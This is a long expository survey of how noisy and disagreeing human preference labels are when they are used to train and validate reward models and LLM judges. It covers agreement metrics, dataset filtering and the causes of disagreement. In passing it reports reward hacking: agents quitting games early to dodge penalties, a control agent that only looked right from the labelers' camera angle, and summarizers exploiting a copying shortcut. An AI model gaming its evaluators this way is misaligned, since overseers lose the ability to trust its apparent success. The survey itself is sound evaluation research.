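# Noise and disagreement in the human judgments used to validate proxy rewards

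## How cheap proxies are checked against human judgment

Developers of AI systems rely on automatic scores to tell good outputs from bad ones. These scores are proxies for human evaluation, which costs far more. Some proxies are models trained on people's preferences, some are language models prompted to grade outputs, and some are test suites for computer code. The usual argument for trusting a proxy is that it agrees with people, but people who compare the same two outputs often disagree with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes two projects in which raters disagreed on a little over a quarter of comparisons. So it matters which people a proxy agrees with, and why the others chose differently.

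### Why developers want a cheap score

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and changes to earn higher rewards. A program can compute the reward for a game of chess, but nobody knows how to write one that computes how good a summary or a piece of medical advice is. Designers can instead reward something measurable that usually accompanies success, but this can go badly wrong. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

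People can often recognise a good result that they could not specify in advance or produce themselves. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for feedback instead of demonstrations, because a person cannot easily demonstrate how a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body should move. But a system may produce millions of outputs during training, and the same paper calls using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive". Evaluation has the same problem on a smaller scale. A team that compares ten versions of a model on a thousand questions needs judgments of ten thousand answers, and each new version adds a thousand more.

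Paul Christiano, the first author of that paper, had already sketched a remedy in a 2016 blog post, *Reward engineering* (the wiki Arbital holds a copy from 24 January 2016). He took the title phrase from Daniel Dewey and used it for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a learned proxy. One of his examples was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the second network's output becomes the training signal for the first.

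Christiano saw the same opportunity in human feedback. He wrote that here we have "direct access to the objective we really care about", and that the only difficulty is that it is impractical to consult it often. He proposed training a learner to predict human judgments, then using the predictions in place of the judgments.

A companion post, *Efficient feedback*, considers a question-answering system. If the system is trained on a database of questions with human-written answers, any answer unlike the human one gets no reward, so the system has to answer as a person would even where stiff, formulaic language would be clearer. Having people rate the system's own answers avoids this problem, but the ratings are specific to one system at one stage of its training, so people have to keep rating as its answers change. Christiano suggested training an evaluator alongside the system to predict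 the ratings, and using limited human effort to label the cases where a label would be most informative. Kaufmann and colleagues also credit him with introducing semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system gets feedback on only part of its experience.

In this proposal, the human rating is the objective. The problem is that ratings are expensive, so a predictor that matched them perfectly would solve it. If the ratings contain mistakes, the predictor is trained on those mistakes too.

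### The validation loop

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a version of GPT-2 that is tiny by current standards. Their procedure still illustrates the loop well because they report the numbers at each step.

To collect comparisons, the researchers hired labelers through Scale AI and gave them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. These labelers formed the rater pool, the group from which raters are drawn. A different team might have used screened experts or done the labelling itself. Each labeler read a text and picked the best of four possible continuations or summaries. The researchers asked for a choice rather than a score because people in early trials had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Showing four options at once also produced more comparisons from each reading of the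 text. Christiano had given a further reason in *Efficient feedback*: an absolute scale needs constant adjustment as a system improves, but people can still judge which output is better.

When several raters judge the same item, the developer has to combine their votes into one label. The common rule is to take the option that most raters chose, so a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers to estimate agreement, and when comparing finished models they reported the majority preference of three labelers. The developer then checks the proxy against the resulting labels, which are often called the gold standard.

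**Fitting or prompting the proxy.** A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to give any response a number. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A. With two answers, the standard assumption is that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues used the four-option version of this formula.

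Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the formula can be derived from a theory of why raters disagree. In this theory, each option has some underlying value, the rater perceives that value with a random disturbance drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the rater picks whichever option looks better. Disagreement is then useful, because the rate at which noisy raters pick the worse answer shows how large the gap in value is, whereas a perfectly reliable rater would show only which answer is better. But this works only if the disturbance behaves as the theory requires. Two groups of raters with opposite and perfectly steady preferences would also produce a split vote, and fitting a reward model in this way would turn that split into a small estimated difference in quality.

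An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs, so it needs no fitting. The prompt contains the criteria and both answers, and the model returns a verdict. Developers then use human labels to test the judge, and usually to revise the prompt as well.

The developer holds some labelled comparisons out of the fitting and counts how often the proxy and the majority human label favour the same answer. If they match on 740 of 1,000 held-out comparisons, the developer will probably report an accuracy of 74%. Strictly speaking, this is an agreement rate. On the other 260, the proxy may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or there may be no right answer.

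A proxy can be checked more reliably in an artificial setting where the true reward of every output is known. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labeler with a sentiment classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews, which always chose the continuation with the higher score. Using the classifier's scores as the true reward, they found that 20,000 to 60,000 queries to this mock labeler were enough to train a system almost as well as direct access to the scores. They write that their queries to human labelers lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs are similar, and that even labelers who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent disagree a good deal.

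The reward model is meant to reduce the number of human judgments that training requires. Training ran for two million episodes, and the reward model scored one output in each. The researchers collected 5,000 human comparisons for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarization, so the model scored roughly 400 outputs per human comparison for style and 33 for summarization.

The reported agreement rate matters most when the proxy is used for training. It calls for caution there because training changes the outputs, and the proxy soon has to score text unlike anything in the held-out set. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting fresh labels during training and refitting the reward model 19 times. On one of the two datasets, labelers preferred the resulting system 71% of the time over one trained on labels collected beforehand.

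The other reason is that the labelers who judged the final systems came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model, which the paper calls "perilous". A good result shows that the system learned to satisfy these raters, but not that satisfying them was the right goal. The summarization systems mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their output even to summaries written by people. The researchers' innocent explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. They also suspected that some labelers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the reward model partly learned that shortcut.

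### Four reasons to pick opposite answers

Take an invented example. Someone asks: "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I use ibuprofen for my back pain?"

Answer A is three sentences long. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taking it with some blood-pressure medicines can harm the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually safer to try first. A pharmacist can check the particular tablet.

Answer B is longer, warmer and more assured. It says yes, most people can take ibuprofen for a few days, at the lowest dose that works and with food. It then gives useful advice about heat, gentle movement, and when to see a doctor about back pain. It doesn't mention kidneys or other medicines.

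One rater picks A and another picks B. The record contains one vote for each, and at least four different stories fit it.

The second rater may have made a mistake. They may have preferred A but clicked the wrong button, or been on their two-hundredth comparison of the day and skimmed past the sentence about kidneys. In either case, they would choose A if asked again after a break.

The two raters may have disagreed because their tastes differ. In that case, both know about the interaction and think the risk from a few days' use is small, but one likes a short, cautious answer and the other thinks a person in pain deserves practical help. They could talk it over and still disagree without either being mistaken.

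The question may be ambiguous, because it does not name the tablet or say how long the person means to take ibuprofen. Raters can then disagree about B while each is right about the case they have in mind. A rater who imagines a single dose alongside a calcium-channel blocker will find B reasonable, but one who imagines weeks of use alongside an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic will think it dangerous, because taking the three together is known to endanger the kidneys.

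Finally, the second rater may have made an error that most raters would share. Few people without medical training know about the interaction, so most would notice that B is thorough and confident but not that anything is missing from it. Here the vote for A came from an unusual rater who happened to know. There is evidence that real raters make such errors. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which people judging language models favoured assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is hard to check without outside help, and a control task in which the agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the camera angle available to the labelers.

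### Why the reason matters

Slips are the easiest of the four to deal with. If A is better and each rater independently slips 10% of the time, the majority label from three raters is wrong 2.8% of the time. Slips are random error, which differs from rater to rater and shrinks as raters are added. They make a decent proxy look worse than it is, because the proxy is marked wrong whenever it is right and the label is wrong. The remedy is more votes per item or shorter shifts.

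Suppose instead that each rater has a 70% chance of choosing B because they can't see the omission. A majority of three picks B 78% of the time and a majority of eleven picks it 92% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong label more likely. This shared bias can shift the proxy's reported accuracy in the opposite direction, making it too high, because a proxy that also favours long and confident answers gains a point here, while one that correctly prefers A loses a point. A different sort of rater, such as a pharmacist, would help, as would giving the existing raters the time and reference material to check the answers.

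When raters disagree because their tastes differ, there is no error for extra votes to remove. If 60% of the pool prefers B and 40% prefers A, a hundred more raters will only measure that split more precisely. The majority label is B, so a proxy that scores A higher is marked wrong for matching the minority. A different pool might produce the opposite label, which would change the proxy's measured "accuracy" on this item even though the proxy stayed the same. The developer has to decide whose taste the system should serve, or use the full split as the standard instead of the majority label.

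An ambiguous question can produce the same 60–40 split, but this is sometimes easy to fix. If the question gives the name of the tablet and the length of treatment, the raters may well agree. Where the developer cannot add these facts because real users do ask vague questions, it might be fairer to accept either answer. Otherwise the score on this item depends mostly on whether the proxy's verdict fits the guess that most raters made about the patient.

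The four reasons will often be mixed together in one dataset, and even in one rater. Vote counts help somewhat to separate them, since a lone dissent among ten raters looks more like a slip than a 6–4 split does, although the dissenter could also be the one rater who knew about the kidneys. A dataset that keeps only the majority labels lacks these counts, so measuring how much raters disagree has to start with the individual votes.

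## How often raters agree in preference datasets

A researcher who has the individual votes can count how often pairs of raters gave the same item the same label. When people choose between two responses to a prompt, two raters usually agree on 60% to 80% of comparisons. Published figures range more widely, from 38% to about 95%, largely because researchers count different things and discard different items before counting.

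### Measures of agreement

The raw agreement rate includes matches that arise by luck. Two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time, and with four responses they agree a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of each label.

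Suppose two raters agree on 73% of items and each chooses A half the time. They would match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of items, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Now suppose two raters agree on 86% of items, but each chooses A 90% of the time. They would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Raw agreement is 13 points higher in the second case, but kappa is less than half as large because two raters who usually choose A would match on most items even without reading them.

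A more extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI assistants apply a person's remembered preferences in the right situations. In one check of its materials, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments, but they used one label so often that the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, which makes kappa −0.010. When annotators judged whether a preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time, and because the labels divided about evenly, kappa was 0.985. The first check had too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could agree on one, so its near-zero kappa doesn't mean that they were guessing.

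Comparisons between two responses mostly avoid this problem, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators favoured the first response in 36.5% of tasks and the second in 41.6%. When the split is even and there are no ties, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 77% gives 0.54.

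In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated single responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In the initial collection, kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness but 0.169 for coherence. Kappa for coherence was probably low partly because the models rarely wrote incoherently. The average coherence rating in the finished dataset was 3.64.

Both of these datasets come from NVIDIA, and both use a weighted version of kappa. Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 4 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. The quadratic version squares the distance between the two ratings, so the larger disagreement counts sixteen times as much:

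weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their distance on the scale, which makes sense for ratings but can obscure opposite choices in graded preferences. If one rater finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, they have chosen different winners, but weighted kappa barely penalises them because their answers are close on the scale. It penalises two raters at least as much when both prefer A, one slightly and one strongly. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted into the share of comparisons on which raters picked the same winner.

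Fleiss' kappa is a common choice for more than two raters. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, gives its formula, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. The observed term is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items. If four raters split 3–1, three of the six pairs agree, so the item scores 50%. If three raters split 2–1, the item scores 33%, although two-thirds of the raters sided with the majority. Agreement between raters is therefore lower than agreement with the majority label on the same votes, and the two are easy to confuse.

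Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, even when some skip items, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between labels. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues preferred Cohen's kappa to alpha or Fleiss' kappa because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same sets of items. But Cohen's kappa is defined for two particular raters, so a single figure for all the annotators has to pool many different pairs.

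### Rates reported since 2019

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two of their tasks, choosing the most positive continuation of a story and choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the authors labelled 100 queries that five hired labelers had already answered. On the story task, pairs of labelers chose the same option 38% of the time, an author and a labeler 44%, and the two authors 62%. On summaries the figures were 46%, 38% and 61%. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and labelers, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat this, but the appendix, which has the full breakdown, gives them as the rates between labelers.)

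These agreement rates are much lower than later ones, but raters chose among four options, so guessing would give only 25% agreement. If the choices were spread evenly over the four positions, kappa was about 0.49 for the authors on the story task and 0.17 for the labelers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarization with two summaries per comparison and much closer supervision of the labelers. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers 73%. The researchers' kappa, about 0.46, was almost the same as in 2019, but the labelers' kappa rose from about 0.28 on Reddit summaries to 0.44. The comparison is rough because picking the best of four summaries, as in 2019, may be harder than picking the better of two, and kappa corrects for guessing but not for difficulty.

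Researchers then moved from summaries to open-ended requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed with each other on 62% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the question. These raters judged early models, whose mistakes were often easy to see, so the rates may not carry over to responses from current systems.

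More recent datasets often record how strongly a rater prefers one response over another. HelpSteer2-Preference did this for English prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, including comparisons in code, science and 13 languages other than English.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair of responses. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues restored the contested items that the original team had removed. They classed a comparison as diverging if raters favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

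Other projects cover more languages and media. *TaP* (2025) uses language models to generate preference data and checks human agreement on 300 samples. In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from native Indonesian speakers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives raters a written criterion for each comparison, and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) deals with the aesthetic quality of images.

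| Source | What raters judged | Options and ties | Selection of raters or items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: Ziegler and colleagues | Story continuations / Reddit summaries | Best of four, no ties | Vendor removed workers who failed benchmark items | Labelers 38% / 46%; author and labeler 44% / 38%; authors 62% / 61% |
| 2020: Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Two; "indifferent" answers left out | Labelers had to agree with researchers in training | Labelers 72%; labeler and researcher 77%; researchers 73%, about 95% after discussion |
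| 2022: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Open-ended requests | Rankings of four to nine responses | Screening for training labelers, none for a held-out group | Training labelers 72.6%; held-out labelers 77.3% |
| 2022: *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Conversations | Two | No selection on agreement | Researcher and crowd worker about 63% |
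| 2023: *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness and safety of responses | Two | Inspection of 10% of labels | 61.65% for one combined question; 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety |
| 2024: Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of single responses | Ratings from 0 to 4 | Initial / improved collection / contested items deleted | Weighted kappa 0.465 / 0.706 / 0.791 |
| 2024: Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | General requests | Six grades, no ties | Raw / outlying labels and contested items deleted / near-ties deleted too | Weighted kappa 0.489 / 0.843 / 0.878 |
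| 2025: Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | General requests | Difference between two ratings; equal ratings are ties | Contested items restored | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025: Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | General requests | Slight or significant preference, ties allowed | All four votes on each pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2025: Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | General, science, code, multilingual | Six grades, no ties | Specialist raters; outlying labels and contested items deleted | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
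| 2025: *TaP* | Chinese requests | Preference labels | 300 random samples | Close to 80% |
| 2025: *Omni-Reward* | Several media, with written criteria | Preference labels | PhD students; 15% of samples removed for lack of consensus | Alpha 0.701 |
| 2025: Wiyono and colleagues | Relevance / fluency in Indonesian | Five-point ratings | Two groups of native speakers | Alpha 0.965 / 0.862 |
| 2026: *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Images | A, tie or B | Panels of five | Fleiss' kappa 0.373, or 0.306 when derived from ratings |
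| 2026: *Reward Lightning* | Generated video | Pairs of videos | Repeated calibration; badly flawed videos excluded | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 |

### How the comparison affects the rate

Raters agree less when the two responses are close in quality. Under the preference formula from the introduction, if the gap in reward is 2, each rater picks the better response 88% of the time, and two independent raters agree on 79% of comparisons. They agree on 61% when the gap is 1 and 50% when there is no gap. The same two raters could therefore seem less reliable on one dataset than on another just because its responses are closer in quality.

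Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar spread in practice. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained system, and about 80% when one came from a simpler model and the other from the person who wrote the post. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Reward models often learn from hard comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues note that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training because they sampled each pair from a single system.

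The treatment of ties can matter as much. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs of responses, rating the first response in each pair as better than, equal to or worse than the second. The groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

The paper also reports 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts "when only considering G/B samples", where G and B stand for good and bad. One group must have called a tie on the remaining 16.5%. Excluding those ties, the groups picked the same winner on 77 of every 83.5 pairs, or 92%. A paper could accurately report 70%, 77% or 92% agreement from these votes, depending on which pairs it counted.

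Other projects decide how to handle ties when they design the rating form. HelpSteer2-Preference offered no tie option, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. This probably lowers measured agreement, since annotators who see no difference still have to pick a side. Leaving out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, as Stiennon and colleagues did, has the opposite effect.

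The wording of the question also affects agreement. When *Safe RLHF* asked for one overall preference, crowd workers had to weigh helpfulness against safety and agreed 61.65% of the time. With a separate question for each quality, agreement rose by about 7 points on helpfulness and 5 on safety. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested going further and asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary. Two raters who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

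Raters tend to agree less when they rate items than when they choose between them. Early trials with a similar result led Ziegler and colleagues to ask for choices. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compares the two methods by turning image ratings into pairwise choices. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for these derived choices and 0.373 for choices raters made directly, and agreement was higher for the direct choices in 12 of 15 groups.

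### Screening, training and discussion

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. New labelers all judged the same set of examples, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who met a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the lowest performers. The remaining labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, on a subset where researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference is not evidence that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other.

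The 77% agreement figure mostly measures how well the raters learned a particular team's criteria, which is useful if those criteria are the human standard. It is a much weaker measure of how often Reddit readers would agree on a summary, because the project had removed people whose judgments persistently differed from the team's.

Anthropic's team selected its crowd workers differently, judging the most prolific ones, about 20 people who supplied roughly 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were. The team guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. When the researchers later checked, they found the 63% agreement, which they called poor. Screening may not explain the whole gap between 63% and 77%, because the tasks and the responses also differed.

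InstructGPT is a better test, and it suggests that labelers selected for agreeing with researchers do not necessarily agree more with each other. Its training labelers had passed a screening test that, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, selected partly for agreement with researchers. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). The held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but were not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points), so the two ranges do not overlap. The reason is unclear, but the held-out group may have judged pairs that differed more in quality.

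Quality checks can select for agreement in a less visible way. The vendor that supplied labelers to Ziegler and colleagues had a few trusted workers label many items, and kept those on which several of them agreed as a benchmark. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and dropped people who did badly on them. This kind of check screens out people who don't read the texts, but it can't test how well anyone judges close calls, because the benchmark excludes items on which the trusted workers disagreed.

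The highest agreement rate in Stiennon and colleagues' work, about 95%, comes from comparisons that the researchers had discussed with each other. Discussion can improve judgments, as when one person points out a factual error that another missed, but it can also lead people to give way to each other. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, urge caution about the 95% for this second reason, citing psychological research in which groups converged because people wanted to conform, without their judgments improving. One way to tell whether discussion had improved judgments or only produced conformity would be to show the comparison, along with any facts that came up, to someone who had not taken part.

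Combining votes avoids the social pressure. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared labels, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so extra raters can reduce at least some of the disagreement. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, because this gave them more comparisons for the same effort.

### Deleting contested items

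Many published agreement rates are calculated after a dataset's makers have removed the items on which raters disagreed. Wang and colleagues are unusually open about this in HelpSteer2. They had at least three annotators rate each response, added two more if the helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart, and then kept the three ratings that agreed most.

The vendor also reviewed annotations by hand and removed those from people who consistently disagreed with others. Together with clearer guidelines, these steps raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. The team then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining ratings were still more than 2 points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. By then, the filtering had removed about half of all annotations.

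HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much deleting data alone can raise measured agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three were too far apart. For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the three closest labels are −1, 2 and 3. They span 4 points, so the task is dropped. Removing tasks whose average rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878. In total, about three in ten tasks were removed.

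Removing outlying labels is, as Wang and colleagues write, "an effective way to improve agreement", but it would also work on raters who chose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of the coins must match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives 100% agreement on every item. The effect is weaker with HelpSteer's six grades and three to five annotators, and those annotators were certainly not choosing at random. Still, a kappa computed after this step doesn't measure how consistent the raters were.

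Deletion may make sense when the data will be used to train a reward model. A label that three people support is more likely to be right, if there is a right answer, and the HelpSteer teams report strong reward models trained on their filtered data. But Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter generally hurt reward model accuracy. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still worth including, and excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help.

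Filtering is a more serious problem for a test set, because the items that remain are the easy ones. For example, Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only the validation labels that they expected to match their own judgment at least 80% of the time. This reduces noise in the choice but doesn't show how the models compare on harder cases.

A program can also choose which items to keep. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses reward models to decide which existing preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then measures how often people agree with the result. When the filter was a single older reward model, people agreed with 69% of the labels it kept. With the paper's own filter, which combines two reward models, they agreed with 86%. This is good evidence that the remaining labels are cleaner, but it doesn't show how people would judge the pairs the filter discarded.

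### Which figures can be compared

Agreement figures are safest to compare when they come from one study that changed one thing at a time. *Safe RLHF* supports a conclusion about the effect of asking raters separate questions, and the three figures for HelpSteer2-Preference support one about the effect of deleting data.

Raw agreement rates for two-option choices are the most comparable figures across studies. They range from about 62% in *Safe RLHF* to 77% in InstructGPT and in Stiennon and colleagues' work, which suggests that raters disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of such comparisons. The differences between projects are much harder to interpret, because nobody has given the different rater pools the same pairs of responses. The four-option results from 2019 can be compared with these figures only after a correction for chance.

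The weighted kappas that include contested items are 0.268 for MultiPref, 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with its deleted items restored, and 0.489 for the raw labels of HelpSteer2-Preference. They are calculated with the same formula but on different scales. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues derived each preference by subtracting one rating from another, so an error in either rating affects the result. The ranking of the three datasets may not mean much, but all three kappas are far below the 0.8 to 0.9 of the filtered releases.

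The gap between HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 and MultiPref's 0.268 does not mean that HelpSteer3-Preference's raters were three times as consistent. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to recruitment, quality control and deletion together. They compare it with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that figure excludes near-ties and the HelpSteer3 analysis includes them, so 0.843 is the closer comparison.

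Even within HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa partly reflects how widely raters spread their grades. The multilingual subset has the lowest kappa, 0.857, against 0.896 for general requests. But its annotators, who worked for a different vendor, also graded more cautiously, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04. When grades are closer together, raters differ less by chance, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the multilingual raters agreed slightly better when agreement is measured by the average squared difference between two raters, which was 0.83 in their subset and 0.87 in the general one.

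The alpha of 0.965 that Wiyono and colleagues report is for ratings of relevance by two groups of annotators, so it doesn't show how often two Indonesian speakers would pick the same response as the better one overall. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, 468 crowd workers rated 900 responses, and alpha was 0.320. That figure compares each worker with the average of the others who rated the same response, so it isn't an agreement rate between two individuals either.

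To judge whether a proxy's score of 74% is good, a developer therefore needs to know how often people agree on the same held-out comparisons, with the same rule for ties and the same items removed. The table doesn't give a typical human rate that can be used instead.

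## Why raters disagree

Individual votes show how often raters disagree but not why. *Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed attempt to find out. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of contested comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, assigned causes to each, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than raters' errors. Their list of causes is useful, but these datasets can't confirm the conclusion, because a single vote doesn't show whether the rater would vote the same way again.

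### Ten causes

The sample came from the diverging comparisons, which make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. These include comparisons where raters had significant preferences for opposite responses, which make up 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The team drew up its categories while reading 100 random diverging comparisons from each dataset. Three authors then labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a single comparison.

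| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
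| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list "acceptable" ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One response says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
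| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two responses object to a prejudiced question in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | An answer about number theory recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset because a single disagreement can have more than one cause. For example, a long answer with headings and a short one without them differ in both verbosity and format, and may also reflect different assumptions about the reader. Disagreements over refusals occur mostly in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset of harmful requests.

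Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified request influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Differing tastes and an ambiguous question, two of the four reasons from the blood-pressure example, would therefore cover most of the sample.

### How far the labels support the claim

With 50 comparisons per dataset, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The difference between 14% for errors in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 is about five comparisons and could easily be chance. The three authors also had to interpret what they read, and they agreed moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa just under 0.6).

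The team labelled only comparisons on which raters disagreed, so even a larger sample of them would not show whether differences in length are more common there than elsewhere. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length, which makes verbosity an easy explanation when raters disagree, but the same difference may be just as common in pairs on which everyone agrees.

The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters miss or consider less serious than others do. None of the ten categories covers slips by the raters themselves, such as clicking the wrong button or stopping reading halfway through, so the labelling couldn't have found them, however common they were.

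Slips alone could produce disagreement on the scale seen in these datasets. If all four raters of a MultiPref comparison strongly prefer the same response, but each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the vote will be split on 34% of comparisons, and each of these will meet the definition of diverging. With three raters, the minimum in HelpSteer2, the figure is 27%. Real raters also call ties and often have only slight preferences, so this calculation doesn't show that slips caused the actual rates of 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but it does show that those rates aren't evidence that raters disagree because of taste rather than error.

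Better evidence for taste would come from raters who describe two responses in the same way and still prefer different ones. In a small check for *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, seven people compared 23 pairs of responses and answered questions about particular attributes. Agreement on overall preference fell as low as 40% on some pairs, while agreement on attributes never fell below 58%. This fits the idea that people weigh the same qualities differently. But the researchers picked most of the pairs because models disagreed about them, so the check can't show how common such differences are.

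Asking raters for their reasons may not reliably show why they disagree. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

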